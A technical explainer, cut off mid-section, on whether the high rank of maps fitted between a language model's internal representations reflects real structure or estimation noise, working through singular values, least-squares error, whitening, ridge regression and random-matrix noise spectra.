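# Is a High-Rank Map Between Neural Representations Real Structure or Estimation Noise?

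## What is a learned map between representations, and what does its rank say?

In neural network research, a learned map is a matrix that transforms one of a network's internal representations into another. Researchers estimate the matrix from data or train it, then study it for clues to how the network works. One property they look at is its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. If the rank is 3, the output depends on only three numbers computed from the input, however long the input is. A full-rank matrix preserves as much information about the input as its size permits.

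Suppose a researcher records 10,000 pairs of vectors from a language model. Each pair holds 1,000 numbers from an early layer and 1,000 from a later one. The researcher fits the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix that best predicts the later numbers from the earlier ones, and finds that it has 1,000 non-zero singular values, so its rank is 1,000. The researcher concludes that the computation between the two layers spreads over a thousand directions, and that describing only a handful of them would leave out most of it. A colleague disagrees that the rank is evidence for this, because a matrix estimated from limited, noisy data has full rank whether the true relation uses ten directions or a thousand.

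This dispute has arisen over weight updates, the changes that further training makes to a model's weight matrices. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that updates from reinforcement learning had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, and took this to mean that the updates span almost the whole space open to them. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) counted the directions in another model's update and got 97% of full rank. The same count on pure noise, the difference between two random initialisations of one model, gave 99.6%. Altaf could easily tell the update from noise with other measures, so the problem was the method of counting directions.

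### Activations and how they vary

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called the activation. The most studied activation is the residual stream, a running list that each layer reads from and adds its result to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for every token that could come next.

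Two numbers specify an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a thousand numbers specify one in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the coordinates, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Computing that sum for an activation gives a single number, which is how far the activation extends in that direction.

Activations vary from token to token, and a covariance matrix describes this variation. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their differences from their means, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The matrix lists the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. In the simplest case, the inputs are isotropic with unit variance, meaning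 they vary equally in all directions, and the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inputs in the 10,000 pairs above are of this kind.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, examined an early block of GPT-2, a small language model, and found that the variance of its inputs was about 30 million times larger along their strongest direction than along their weakest. This matters when interpreting a map because a matrix may strongly stretch a direction along which the inputs hardly vary. For example, a stretch of 5 moves the output by only 0.05 if activations vary by 0.01 along that direction, while a stretch of 0.1 moves it by 10 if they vary by 100.

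### Singular values, rank and truncation

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns an input (x, y) into the output (3x, 4x + 5y). It stretches and turns most inputs. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1). These two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs, since 3 × 3 + 9 × (−1) = 0. The input (1, 1) has length √2 and its output has length √90, so the matrix stretches it by a factor of √45, or about 6.71. It stretches (1, −1) by a factor of √5, or about 2.24.

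Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions. Finding them is the singular value decomposition, and the stretching factors, listed from largest to smallest, are the singular values. In symbols,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is an input direction of length 1, each u is an output direction of length 1, and each σ is a singular value. A single term does something very simple: it measures how far the input extends along v, multiplies by σ, and lays the result along u. The example splits into a term with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and a term with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which add up to the original matrix.

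The squared singular values, 45 and 5, sum to 50, as do the squares of the four entries (9 + 0 + 16 + 25). The decomposition divides this total, which is the squared size of the matrix, between two directions, and the stronger one accounts for 90% of it.

Rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so the example has rank 2. Truncating a matrix keeps its largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Truncating the example to rank 1 gives the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), which sends (1, −1) to zero and every other input to a multiple of (1, 3). By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-1 matrix is closer to the original in total squared difference between entries.

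A small change to a matrix can raise its rank in this strict sense. Changing the last entry of the truncated matrix from 4.5 to 4.51 brings the rank back to 2, though the new singular value is only about 0.002. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves more generally that adding a random matrix, drawn from any continuous distribution, to a matrix of less than full rank raises the rank with probability one. Strict rank counts every non-zero singular value equally, so the 0.002 has the same weight as the 6.71. Measures called effective rank give small singular values less weight, but there are several, and they can give widely different values for the same matrix.

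### Where learned maps come from

The most direct way to learn a map is least-squares regression. Given pairs of vectors from two layers, or from two different models, it finds the matrix that predicts one vector in each pair from the other with the smallest total squared error. Whipp fitted such maps across feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, from the 768 input numbers to the 768 output numbers. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps between the residual streams of 11 models, for all 110 ordered pairs, using ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large matrix entries.

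A lens decodes an activation from the middle of the network into a prediction of the next token, so researchers can follow how the prediction develops from layer to layer. Some lenses contain a matrix trained by gradient descent. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) adjust the matrix's entries in many small steps until the decoded prediction resembles the model's final one.

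An averaged Jacobian requires no fitting. The entry in row i and column j of a Jacobian is the change in output i per tiny change in input j. A transformer's Jacobian varies with context, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that the singular values of such an average can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

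Researchers also apply the same analysis to matrices of paired activation differences, although these are tables of data more than maps. Each row is the difference between activations recorded under two conditions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and builds a steering vector (a vector added to activations to change behaviour) from the strongest singular directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses pairs of contrasting prompts and keeps four directions.

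The published dispute above is about weight updates. A weight update is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before. Multiplying an input by the update gives the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix's output for that input.

### What a low or a high rank would mean

Altaf states the usual reading of a weight update, that low rank suggests a small, targeted change and full rank a diffuse one. Researchers often read other maps the same way, and they like low rank for practical reasons. If a map on 1,000-dimensional activations has rank 3, its output depends on three numbers computed from the input, and the other 997 input directions make no difference. A researcher can try to name each of these numbers by looking at the texts that give it large values, then remove or amplify one and observe what the model does.

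Adding a single direction to a model's residual stream makes the model decline harmless requests. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Armstrong and colleagues used their fitted maps to carry such directions from one model to another. When the fitting data included 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, the carried direction had, on average, 102% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

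Still, a model may represent a behaviour with several directions even when one is enough to control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. A single direction therefore describes the effect of steering better than it describes how the model represents refusal.

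If a high rank is real, that worry applies more generally. Each of many directions would carry a little of the computation, and naming the top few would miss something the network needs. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found this in networks whose units feed back into one another. A low-rank core of the connections generated the dominant pattern of activity, but accurate localisation and robustness to unfamiliar inputs required additional higher-rank parts. Experimenters can read a network's own connectivity matrix exactly, so sampling error in a fit cannot explain this result. The result does not establish whether the weak directions of a *fitted* map also matter.

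### Three ranks that are easy to confuse

"The rank of the map" can refer to the rank of the estimate, the rank of the true map, or the rank that suffices for a task.

The estimate is the matrix a researcher computes from finite data. The true map is the matrix that the same procedure would produce with unlimited data of the same kind. It exists even when the network's computation is far from linear, because that computation still has a best linear approximation. The distinction is less clear for a weight update, where the matrix is known exactly and "noise" has to mean whatever chance effects in training and rounding added to it. The sufficient rank is the lowest rank at which a map still does a stated task about as well as the full map.

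The rank of the true map, the rank of its estimate and the rank sufficient for a task can all differ. Suppose the true map turns (x, y, z) into (2x, y, 0). Its singular values are 2, 1 and 0, so its rank is 2. An estimate from noisy data might have the rows (2.03, 0.02, −0.05), (0.04, 0.97, 0.03) and (−0.02, 0.06, 0.08). Its singular values are about 2.03, 0.97 and 0.08, so its rank is 3. If the task is to tell whether the first output number is positive, the estimate truncated to its largest singular value still gives the right answer for nearly every input, so the sufficient rank is 1.

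The order need not be 3, 2, 1. An estimate's rank can be lower than the true rank if the data are scarce. For example, the table of differences in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has 288 rows for each type of contrast and subject area, so its rank cannot exceed 288, regardless of the model.

Sufficient rank depends on the task. A rank-one map would be enough to carry one refusal direction into another model, because only the image of that direction matters. The rank needed to predict a block's whole output depends on the block. Whipp looked for the lowest rank at which a linear map reaches 90% of the full map's explained variance, and found 1 for a block of GPT-2 and 376 for a block of Pythia-160m, which has the same width.

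We also cannot infer the sufficient rank from the measured rank. Mukherjee and colleagues reported near-full ranks for updates from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took updates from the same type of training, kept only the top singular direction of each matrix, and rescaled it to the size of the full update. The resulting models reached on average 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. That ratio includes whatever the base models could already do, so it somewhat overstates the single direction's contribution, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these tests depend on every direction in the update.

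In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) found the opposite in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Truncating the weight changes to rank 50 kept about 88% of their squared size but reduced accuracy to chance. At rank 64, accuracy ranged from about 3% to 87%, depending on the model and training settings. Xu truncated all the matrices at once, so part of the damage may come from errors compounding across matrices. Even so, the weak directions clearly affected accuracy, though they held only about 12% of the squared size. A large error can also have little effect. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), a rotation fitted between two models' activations leaves an error nearly as large as the target activations and spread over many directions. This error has little effect on function because 93% of it lies outside the ten directions in which the target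 varies most.

How the rank is reduced also matters. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that truncating an already trained lens to rank 64 raised its error at the final layer by 54%, while a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens.

Two possible true maps make the opening dispute precise. Suppose the noise in each of the 1,000 output numbers has a standard deviation of 1. A concentrated map has ten singular values of 1 and the rest zero, while a diffuse map has a thousand singular values of 0.1. In both maps the squared singular values sum to 10, against a total noise variance of 1,000, so each map explains about 1% of the variance in the outputs. The concentrated map has rank 10, so ten directions capture everything it can predict. The diffuse map has rank 1,000, and capturing 90% of what it explains takes 900 directions. A least-squares fit to 10,000 pairs has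 rank 1,000 in both cases.

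## Why does a map fitted to limited data come out with full rank?

A least-squares fit returns the true map plus an error matrix, and the error matrix has full rank on its own. A single coefficient shows where the error comes from. Take one input number x and one output number y = wx + e, where w is the true coefficient and e is noise. Least squares estimates w by summing xy over all the pairs and dividing by the sum of x². Since xy = wx² + xe, the estimate is

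ŵ = w + (sum of xe) / (sum of x²)

The noise e is unrelated to the input x, so the products xe average to zero in the long run, but they never cancel exactly in a finite sample. If x and e have variance 1 and there are 10,000 pairs, the sum of xe is typically about 100 away from zero, while the sum of x² is about 10,000. The error in the estimate of w is the ratio of the two sums, or about 0.01. A coefficient whose true value is zero might therefore be estimated as 0.008 or −0.013. A map with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million coefficients, and nearly all of them have errors of about this size.

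### The error matrix

For many inputs and outputs, let X be a matrix with one row of inputs per pair, Y the matrix of outputs, and E the matrix of noise. Then

Y = XW + E

The pairs are stored as rows, so W multiplies from the right and is the transpose of the kind of matrix in the earlier examples. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values.

Least squares picks the Ŵ that minimises the sum of the squared entries of Y − XŴ. At the minimum no small change to Ŵ can reduce that sum, which requires Xᵀ(Y − XŴ) = 0. Solving for Ŵ gives

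Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

and replacing Y with XW + E gives

Ŵ = W + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

This is the matrix version of the one-coefficient formula. The entries of XᵀE are sums of products of each input with the noise in each output, and the entries of XᵀX, the scatter matrix, are sums of products of the inputs with one another.

The inverse exists only if the sampled inputs vary in every direction. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that this holds with probability one if there are at least as many pairs as input dimensions and the inputs have zero probability of falling on any given hyperplane (a flat slice through the origin, one dimension short of the whole space). Given such inputs and Gaussian noise, the error matrix can take any value, with a smooth probability density. Square matrices of less than full rank are those with determinant zero. They take up no volume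 among all square matrices, just as a surface takes up no volume in a room, so a random matrix with a density has zero probability of being one of them. Adding W to the error only shifts the density, so the estimate has full rank with probability one, whatever the rank of W.

### What counts as noise

A transformer run twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from rounding, so there may be no measurement error. E still exists because it is the part of the output that the input does not linearly predict. Mourtada defines it as what remains after subtracting the best linear prediction, which makes it uncorrelated with the input by construction. In a map between two layers at one token position, E includes what attention brings in from other positions and the nonlinear part of the computation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, single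 out the nonlinear part as an error that no linear map can remove.

For example, let x be a standard Gaussian number and let y = x² − 1. Although x determines y exactly, the best linear prediction of y is zero, so all of y counts as noise. A regression on 10,000 values of x gives a slope of around 0.03, positive or negative, and a new sample gives a different slope. The usual formula, which assumes noise of constant variance, gives a standard error of only 0.014. This is too low because the residuals are largest where x is farthest from zero, and those points affect the slope most.

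We therefore cannot tell from a fit whether its residual is randomness or computation that the map doesn't model. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) encountered this problem in *More Than a Toy*, in regressions on the internal representations of image networks. They conclude that noise and signal are interchangeable in high dimensions, because one can rewrite either noise or a nonlinear remainder as an extra input dimension that the sample hardly constrains. A direction in a fitted map can thus be statistical noise, meaning that it would come out differently with other texts, even though the network computed every number used in the fit.

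### Where the error is largest

The inverse scatter matrix makes the error larger in directions where the inputs vary less. For one output with noise variance σ², *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the covariance of the error as σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. If the inputs have variance s² along a direction, the standard error of the coefficient for that direction is therefore about σ/(s√n), where n is the number of pairs.

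Suppose a map has two inputs and two outputs. The first input has variance 1, the second has variance 0.01, and the noise has standard deviation 1. With 10,000 pairs, the scatter matrix has about 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal, so the standard error is 0.01 for the first input's coefficients and 0.1 for the second's. Suppose also that the true map's only non-zero entry is a coefficient of 0.05 from the first input to the first output. A typical fit would have the rows (0.06, −0.01) and (0.08, −0.11), where each row holds one input's coefficients.

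The singular values of this fit are about 0.143 and 0.040. The input direction for the larger value lies mostly along the second input (89% of its squared length), which has no effect on the true map's output. A researcher who examined the top singular direction to find the map's main effect would be looking mostly at noise.

The problem can be far worse with real activations. Whipp found a 30-million-fold range of input variance in one GPT-2 block. At that range, the standard error of a least-squares coefficient would be about 5,500 times as large along the weakest direction as along the strongest.

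### Whitening a fitted map

The remedy is to multiply the fitted map by the square root of the scatter matrix. In the example, the square root has 100 and 10 on its diagonal, so the rows of the fit become (6, −1) and (0.8, −1.1). The errors, which were 0.01 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, become 1 in both, and the true coefficient goes from 0.05 to 5. The singular values of the whitened map are about 6.2 and 0.9, and the larger one now corresponds to the real direction.

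In general, whitening turns the error (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE into (XᵀX)^(−1/2)XᵀE. For one output, the covariance of this is

(XᵀX)^(−1/2)Xᵀ · σ²I · X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) = σ²I

So every entry of the whitened error has variance σ², and the entries are independent if the noise is Gaussian. This holds exactly for any inputs with an invertible scatter matrix. The question about rank then becomes the standard problem of how a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers looks with or without a true map added to it.

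Whitening also makes the singular values more meaningful, because they then equal those of XŴ, the table of predictions on the fitted data. A direction therefore ranks high only if it accounts for much of the predicted output. Mourtada similarly notes that prediction error stays the same under any invertible linear change of the inputs. Uneven inputs make the map's entries harder to estimate without making the outputs harder to predict.

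The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from pair to pair, equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. If the noise is unequal or correlated across outputs, we must also multiply the map on the output side by the inverse square root of the noise covariance. This correction is probably often necessary for transformers, because a few of their activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Ostrow and colleagues point out.

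### The common example

Return to the concentrated map and the diffuse map, each fitted to 10,000 pairs with noise of standard deviation 1. A million coefficients with a squared error of about 1/10,000 each would make a total squared error of 100. The exact expectation for Gaussian inputs is a little higher. The step that raises it is the average of an inverse scatter matrix, which *Lower Bounds and a Near-Optimal Shrinkage Estimator for Least Squares* (2020) also uses: with n samples in d dimensions, it is the inverse covariance matrix divided by n − d − 1. For one output this gives Mourtada's formula

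expected error = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

which is 1,000/8,999, or 0.111. Over 1,000 outputs the total squared error is about 111.

The true map has a total squared size of 10, so the error matrix is about eleven times as large by this measure, and about 92% of the fitted map's squared size is noise. These figures are the same for the concentrated and the diffuse map because the least-squares error does not depend on W.

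Gaussian inputs are also close to the best case. Mourtada proves that, with Gaussian noise of this strength, no distribution of inputs gives an expected error below σ²d / (n − d + 1), which here again comes to 111 over all outputs. The expected error is larger if a few samples have unusually high leverage, as outlying activations would, meaning that their own outputs largely determine the fit at those points.

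Checking the fit against the data that produced it would not reveal the problem. On those 10,000 pairs, the fitted map explains about 11% of the output variance, though the true map explains only 1%, because a thousand free coefficients per output can fit a tenth of the noise. On new pairs, its squared error is about 1,111 per pair, which is worse than the 1,010 from a map of zeros. Least squares would need about 101,000 pairs to match that zero map.

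Now suppose the true map explains half of the output variance, so its total squared size is 1,000. The error is still 111, a ninth of the signal, and the fitted map explains about 44% of the variance in new data out of a possible 50%. For most purposes, 10,000 pairs are then enough. Whether a dataset is large enough depends on the strength of the relation as well as the ratio of samples to dimensions. The weak part of the map, whose rank is in dispute, may still be almost entirely noise even when the map as a whole is well estimated.

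Even when the fit is good, the estimate's strict rank is a poor guide to the rank of the true map. If the true map that explains half the variance had only ten nonzero singular values, each equal to 10, the estimate would still have rank 1,000, with ten directions from the true map and 990 from estimation error.

### Fewer samples than dimensions

With fewer pairs than input dimensions, the scatter matrix has no inverse and infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the map whose squared entries have the smallest sum. Hastie and colleagues explain that this solution lies in the row space of X, so it responds only to input directions in the span of the sampled inputs. Its rank therefore cannot exceed the number of pairs, and with noise it equals that number, as long as there are at least as many outputs as pairs. Noise gives a fit to 300 pairs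 rank 300, just as it gives a fit to 10,000 pairs rank 1,000, so neither rank is informative about the true map.

Hastie and colleagues derive the error on both sides of the point where samples equal dimensions. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. For isotropic inputs and one output, the noise contributes σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the squared error if γ is below 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) if it is above 1. In the second case the fit also misses the part of the true map that lies outside the sampled directions, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of its squared size. Applied to the common example, where the true map has squared size 10, the formulas give these totals:

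| Pairs | Rank of the fit | Squared size of the true map missed | Squared error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 111 |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 900 | 1 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | no finite value |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 111 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

The error rises sharply near 1,000 pairs because a nearly square table of random inputs almost always has some direction in which the samples hardly vary, and the inverse scatter matrix greatly magnifies the noise in that direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the interpolation peak. With still fewer pairs, the error falls again because the minimum-norm rule can spread the fit over many small coefficients.

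Fitting a map to 100 pairs produces the same total noise error as fitting it to 10,000. With 100 pairs, however, the error is confined to 100 directions, so its squared size in each is about ten times as large. Comparisons between the spectra of maps fitted to different amounts of data should account for this, because the number and strength of the noise directions are not properties of the network.

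The fit at 100 pairs has missed nine-tenths of the true map, so its low error also doesn't indicate a good estimate. The missed part would grow if the true map were larger, and Mourtada shows that the worst-case error of any estimator is unbounded when there are fewer samples than dimensions.

### Ridge regression

With a ridge penalty on the squared size of the map, the solution is

Ŵ = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹XᵀY

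where k sets the strength of the penalty. Along a direction in which the scatter matrix has the value a, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by a/(a + k). In the two-input example with k = 100, the factors are 10,000/10,100 = 0.99 for the first input and 100/200 = 0.5 for the second. The penalty halves the unreliable row and barely touches the reliable one, and the singular values of the fit fall from 0.143 and 0.040 to about 0.084 and 0.034.

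No finite penalty makes the factor zero in a direction that the inputs cover. In matrix terms, ridge multiplies the least-squares fit by an invertible matrix, which cannot change its rank. A full-rank ridge map is thus no better evidence than a full-rank least-squares map. (Reduced-rank regression, which limits the rank directly, is a different method.)

Ridge improves prediction but does little to show which directions are real. Hastie and colleagues show that with isotropic inputs, the best-tuned penalty beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of samples to dimensions. In a simulation in *Ridge Regularization* (2020), the error of the minimum-norm fit rises and then falls as dimensions increase, while the error of the best-tuned ridge fit stays fairly flat. In the common example, the best penalty is ten times the typical value of the scatter matrix, so ridge shrinks the whole map to about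 an eleventh of its size. The total squared error drops from 111 to about 9.1, barely better than the 10 for a map of zeros. Because the inputs vary almost equally in all directions, ridge shrinks true and false directions by much the same factor and leaves their order nearly unchanged.

### Tokens from one text are not independent samples

The formulas so far count independent pairs, but researchers usually collect many tokens from each text. A dataset of 1,000 distinct pairs copied ten times each would have 10,000 rows but produce the same fit as the 1,000 originals. Neighbouring tokens are also partly redundant. They share a topic, an author and much of their context, so both their activations and the errors in predicting them tend to be alike.

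The error in a coefficient comes from the sum of the products xe of input and error, so it depends on how strongly these products correlate within a text. Suppose the 10,000 pairs come from 100 texts with 100 tokens each, and any two products from the same text have a correlation of 0.05, which is too small to notice in a plot. The variance of the sum is then larger by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, so the dataset estimates one coefficient only as precisely as about 1,700 independent pairs would. A correlation of 0.05 can arise, for example, if inputs in the same text have a correlation of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. If either correlation were zero, the products would be uncorrelated and the variance would not increase.

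Dependence between tokens also makes a check on held-out data unreliable if tokens from the same text appear in both the training and held-out sets. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), which trains classifiers on activations recorded during reasoning, avoids this by keeping each reasoning chain within a single set.

### Averages of Jacobians

An averaged Jacobian is computed from a sample of prompts, even though it involves no regression. The average over N prompts equals J̄, the average over unlimited prompts, plus the mean of the N prompts' deviations from J̄. If a single prompt's deviation has expected squared size V, the error of the average has expected squared size V/N. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) gives a matching bound on the error in its strongest direction, provided no single matrix in the average can be too large.

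The error in an average Jacobian has a different source from the error in least squares. If y = wx + e, where e comes from other tokens and does not depend on x, the derivative of y with respect to x is exactly w, so one prompt is enough to find it. The average Jacobian has error only because the derivative changes with context. For y = x² − 1, the derivative is 2x, and its average over 10,000 samples is off by about 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the regression slope. The true value of both is zero. Yan and colleagues show that for Gaussian inputs, the average Jacobian always equals the least-squares map fitted to unlimited data. For other inputs, the two can differ.

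There is also no inverse scatter matrix to magnify the error where inputs vary little. The error is instead largest where the network's response varies most from context to context. Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging suppresses responses that point in unrelated directions in different contexts. In a finite average the suppression is incomplete, since a response with no consistent direction still leaves 1/N of its squared size behind. These remnants generally point in many directions and add weak singular values to the average. (Mixing contexts can raise the rank even with unlimited prompts, which is a separate effect.)

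*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens by default. When varying the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000, it finds that 10 are enough to beat two other lenses at revealing intermediate concepts, with modest gains after that. This is good evidence that a few sequences are enough to estimate the directions used for reading out concepts, but weak evidence about the tail of the spectrum, because a test that depends mainly on strong directions can level off while the weak ones are still mostly error. The paper also reports that individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, so a few prompts can dominate the mean, and the 128,000 token positions therefore overstate the effective sample size. Yan and colleagues similarly found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the squared size of the Jacobians,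 and that using only the top 10% to 20% of positions improved their lens.

Some public lenses use much less data. One for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, released as *jspace-lenses*, averages 40 prompts, and the running mean was still changing by about 5% at the end. The error in the mean could be much larger than 5%, because the fortieth prompt moves the mean by only a fortieth of its deviation. If the 5% is the effect of the last prompt, that prompt's Jacobian differed from the mean by about twice the mean's own size. If deviations of that size are typical, the error would be about 2/√40, or 32% of the size of the mean.

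### Random probes

According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), which also builds linear maps by averaging Jacobians, computing a full Jacobian takes as many passes through the network as the activation has coordinates, while multiplying the Jacobian by one vector takes a small fixed number. Some researchers therefore estimate the matrix from random vectors, or probes. Let z be a column of d random signs, each +1 or −1. One backward pass gives zᵀJ, and z(zᵀJ) equals J on average because the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix.

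Each such product has rank one, however complicated J is. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) notes that an average of s rank-one terms has rank s, so the rank here can simply be the number of probes. A single term is also a very poor estimate of J, with an expected squared error of d − 1 times the squared size of J. Averaging s independent terms divides this error by s.

Another release, *jspace-lenses*, contains a lens for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, made with 32 probes and 1,000 prompts. If the software draws 32 new independent probes for every prompt, it uses 32,000 in total. The average can then have full rank, and probing alone adds an error of at least 4,095/32,000, or 13%, of the squared size of the map. If the software is instead set to reuse the same 32 probes for every prompt, that setting would limit the measured rank to at most 32.

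Refitting with new data and new probes measures both kinds of error together. *JLD* (2026) does this for a matrix that describes how sensitive an image model's output is to changes in its activations. Two refits differed from the released matrix by 8.4% of its size. If the errors are independent and equally large, each matrix is off by about 6%. The top 64 directions were much more stable. Replacing one refit's top 64 with the other's lost at most 0.35% of the sensitivity they captured. The leading directions can therefore agree even when the rest have substantial error.

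### Maps trained by gradient descent

Training a linear map by gradient descent instead of solving for it directly does not remove the estimation error. Hastie and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero with a small enough step size, converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution. With more samples than dimensions, this is the ordinary least-squares fit, so the trained map has the same noise.

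Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. In the two-input example with a step size of 1/10,000, the first input's coefficients reach their final values in a single step, while the second input's coefficients close 1% of the remaining gap at each step. After 70 steps, the second input's coefficients have reached about half their final values, the same as under the ridge penalty of 100. They are small but nonzero, so the rank is already 2.

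The starting point can also determine the rank. Each gradient step changes the map only along input directions present in the data, so a map that starts as a random full-rank matrix keeps that matrix's effect on all other directions. Lenses often start from the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged and has full rank before any training. In the low-rank lenses of Pettyjohn and colleagues, the trained part has rank at most 64 by default, but the complete map is the identity plus that part, so the complete map's rank is close to the full width of the model. Subtracting the starting point from the trained map gives the informative matrix, because it contains only what training changed.

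Even after this subtraction, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the change learned by an unrestricted lens on GPT-2 had a numerical rank near the maximum throughout training. Its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of its squared size. Either random variation between training batches or a real need for many directions could spread the change this widely. Lenses trained at rank 64 also succeed, so predicting the model's output probably does not require all of these directions, but this result does not show how much of the remaining 41% is noise.

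## What singular values would noise alone produce?

Whitening a fitted map turns its estimation error into a matrix of independent random numbers with equal variance. The singular values of a large matrix like this are predictable. Any two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of Gaussian numbers have nearly the same spectrum, so a researcher can work out the noise spectrum in advance and look for singular values that don't fit it.

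### The noise bulk

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives this spectrum. Take a noise matrix with d rows and p columns, where d is no larger than p, and let its entries have variance σ². Divide each squared singular value by pσ² and call the result x. As the matrix grows while keeping its shape, the density of these values approaches

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcx)

where c = d/p, a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)². The density is zero outside the range from a to b, so the singular values themselves run from

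σ(√p − √d) to σ(√p + √d)

This continuous band is the noise bulk, and its top is the bulk edge. The entries need not be Gaussian. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) assume only that they are independent and identically distributed, with zero mean and a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails.

In the common example, d and p are both 1,000 and σ is 1, so the singular values of the whitened noise range from 0 to about 63. Because the matrix is square, their histogram is shaped like a quarter circle, highest near zero and falling to zero at about 63. Half of the thousand values are below about 26, and around 20 are below 1, but none is exactly zero. Plotted in order, they form a smooth, slowly falling curve that could easily be mistaken for a computation spread over hundreds of directions.

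With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the bulk would run from about 22 to 42. The largest noise singular value would be less than twice the smallest, so the spectrum would look almost flat.

The number of pairs does not appear in these formulas, so the whitened noise reaches 63 whether there are 10,000 pairs or a million. More data make the signal larger, because whitening multiplies the true map by the square root of the scatter matrix, or roughly √n for isotropic inputs with unit variance. With 10,000 pairs, the concentrated map's singular values of 1 become about 100 and the diffuse map's values of 0.1 become about 10.

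### Fluctuations of the largest noise value

The edge formula is exact only in the limit of large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest noise value varies from sample to sample, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) gives the scale of this variation. In the common example, the largest noise value averages about 63.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. It exceeds 63.4 in 5% of samples and 63.6 in 1%.

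These percentages give the comparison with the edge a known false alarm rate. A researcher who fits maps at 40 layers and uses the 5% threshold should expect two false alarms if no layer has any signal. The correction to the edge is tiny for large maps, but for a 20 by 20 map the standard deviation is about 5% of the edge, so a value slightly above the edge is weak evidence of signal.

### The detection limit

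A true direction may be too weak to produce a singular value that stands apart from those produced by noise. Baik and colleagues studied this threshold for sample covariance matrices when all but a few of the true variances equal 1. With N variables and M samples, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if some true variance exceeds 1 + √(N/M), which is 1.32 for 1,000 variables and 10,000 samples. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data.

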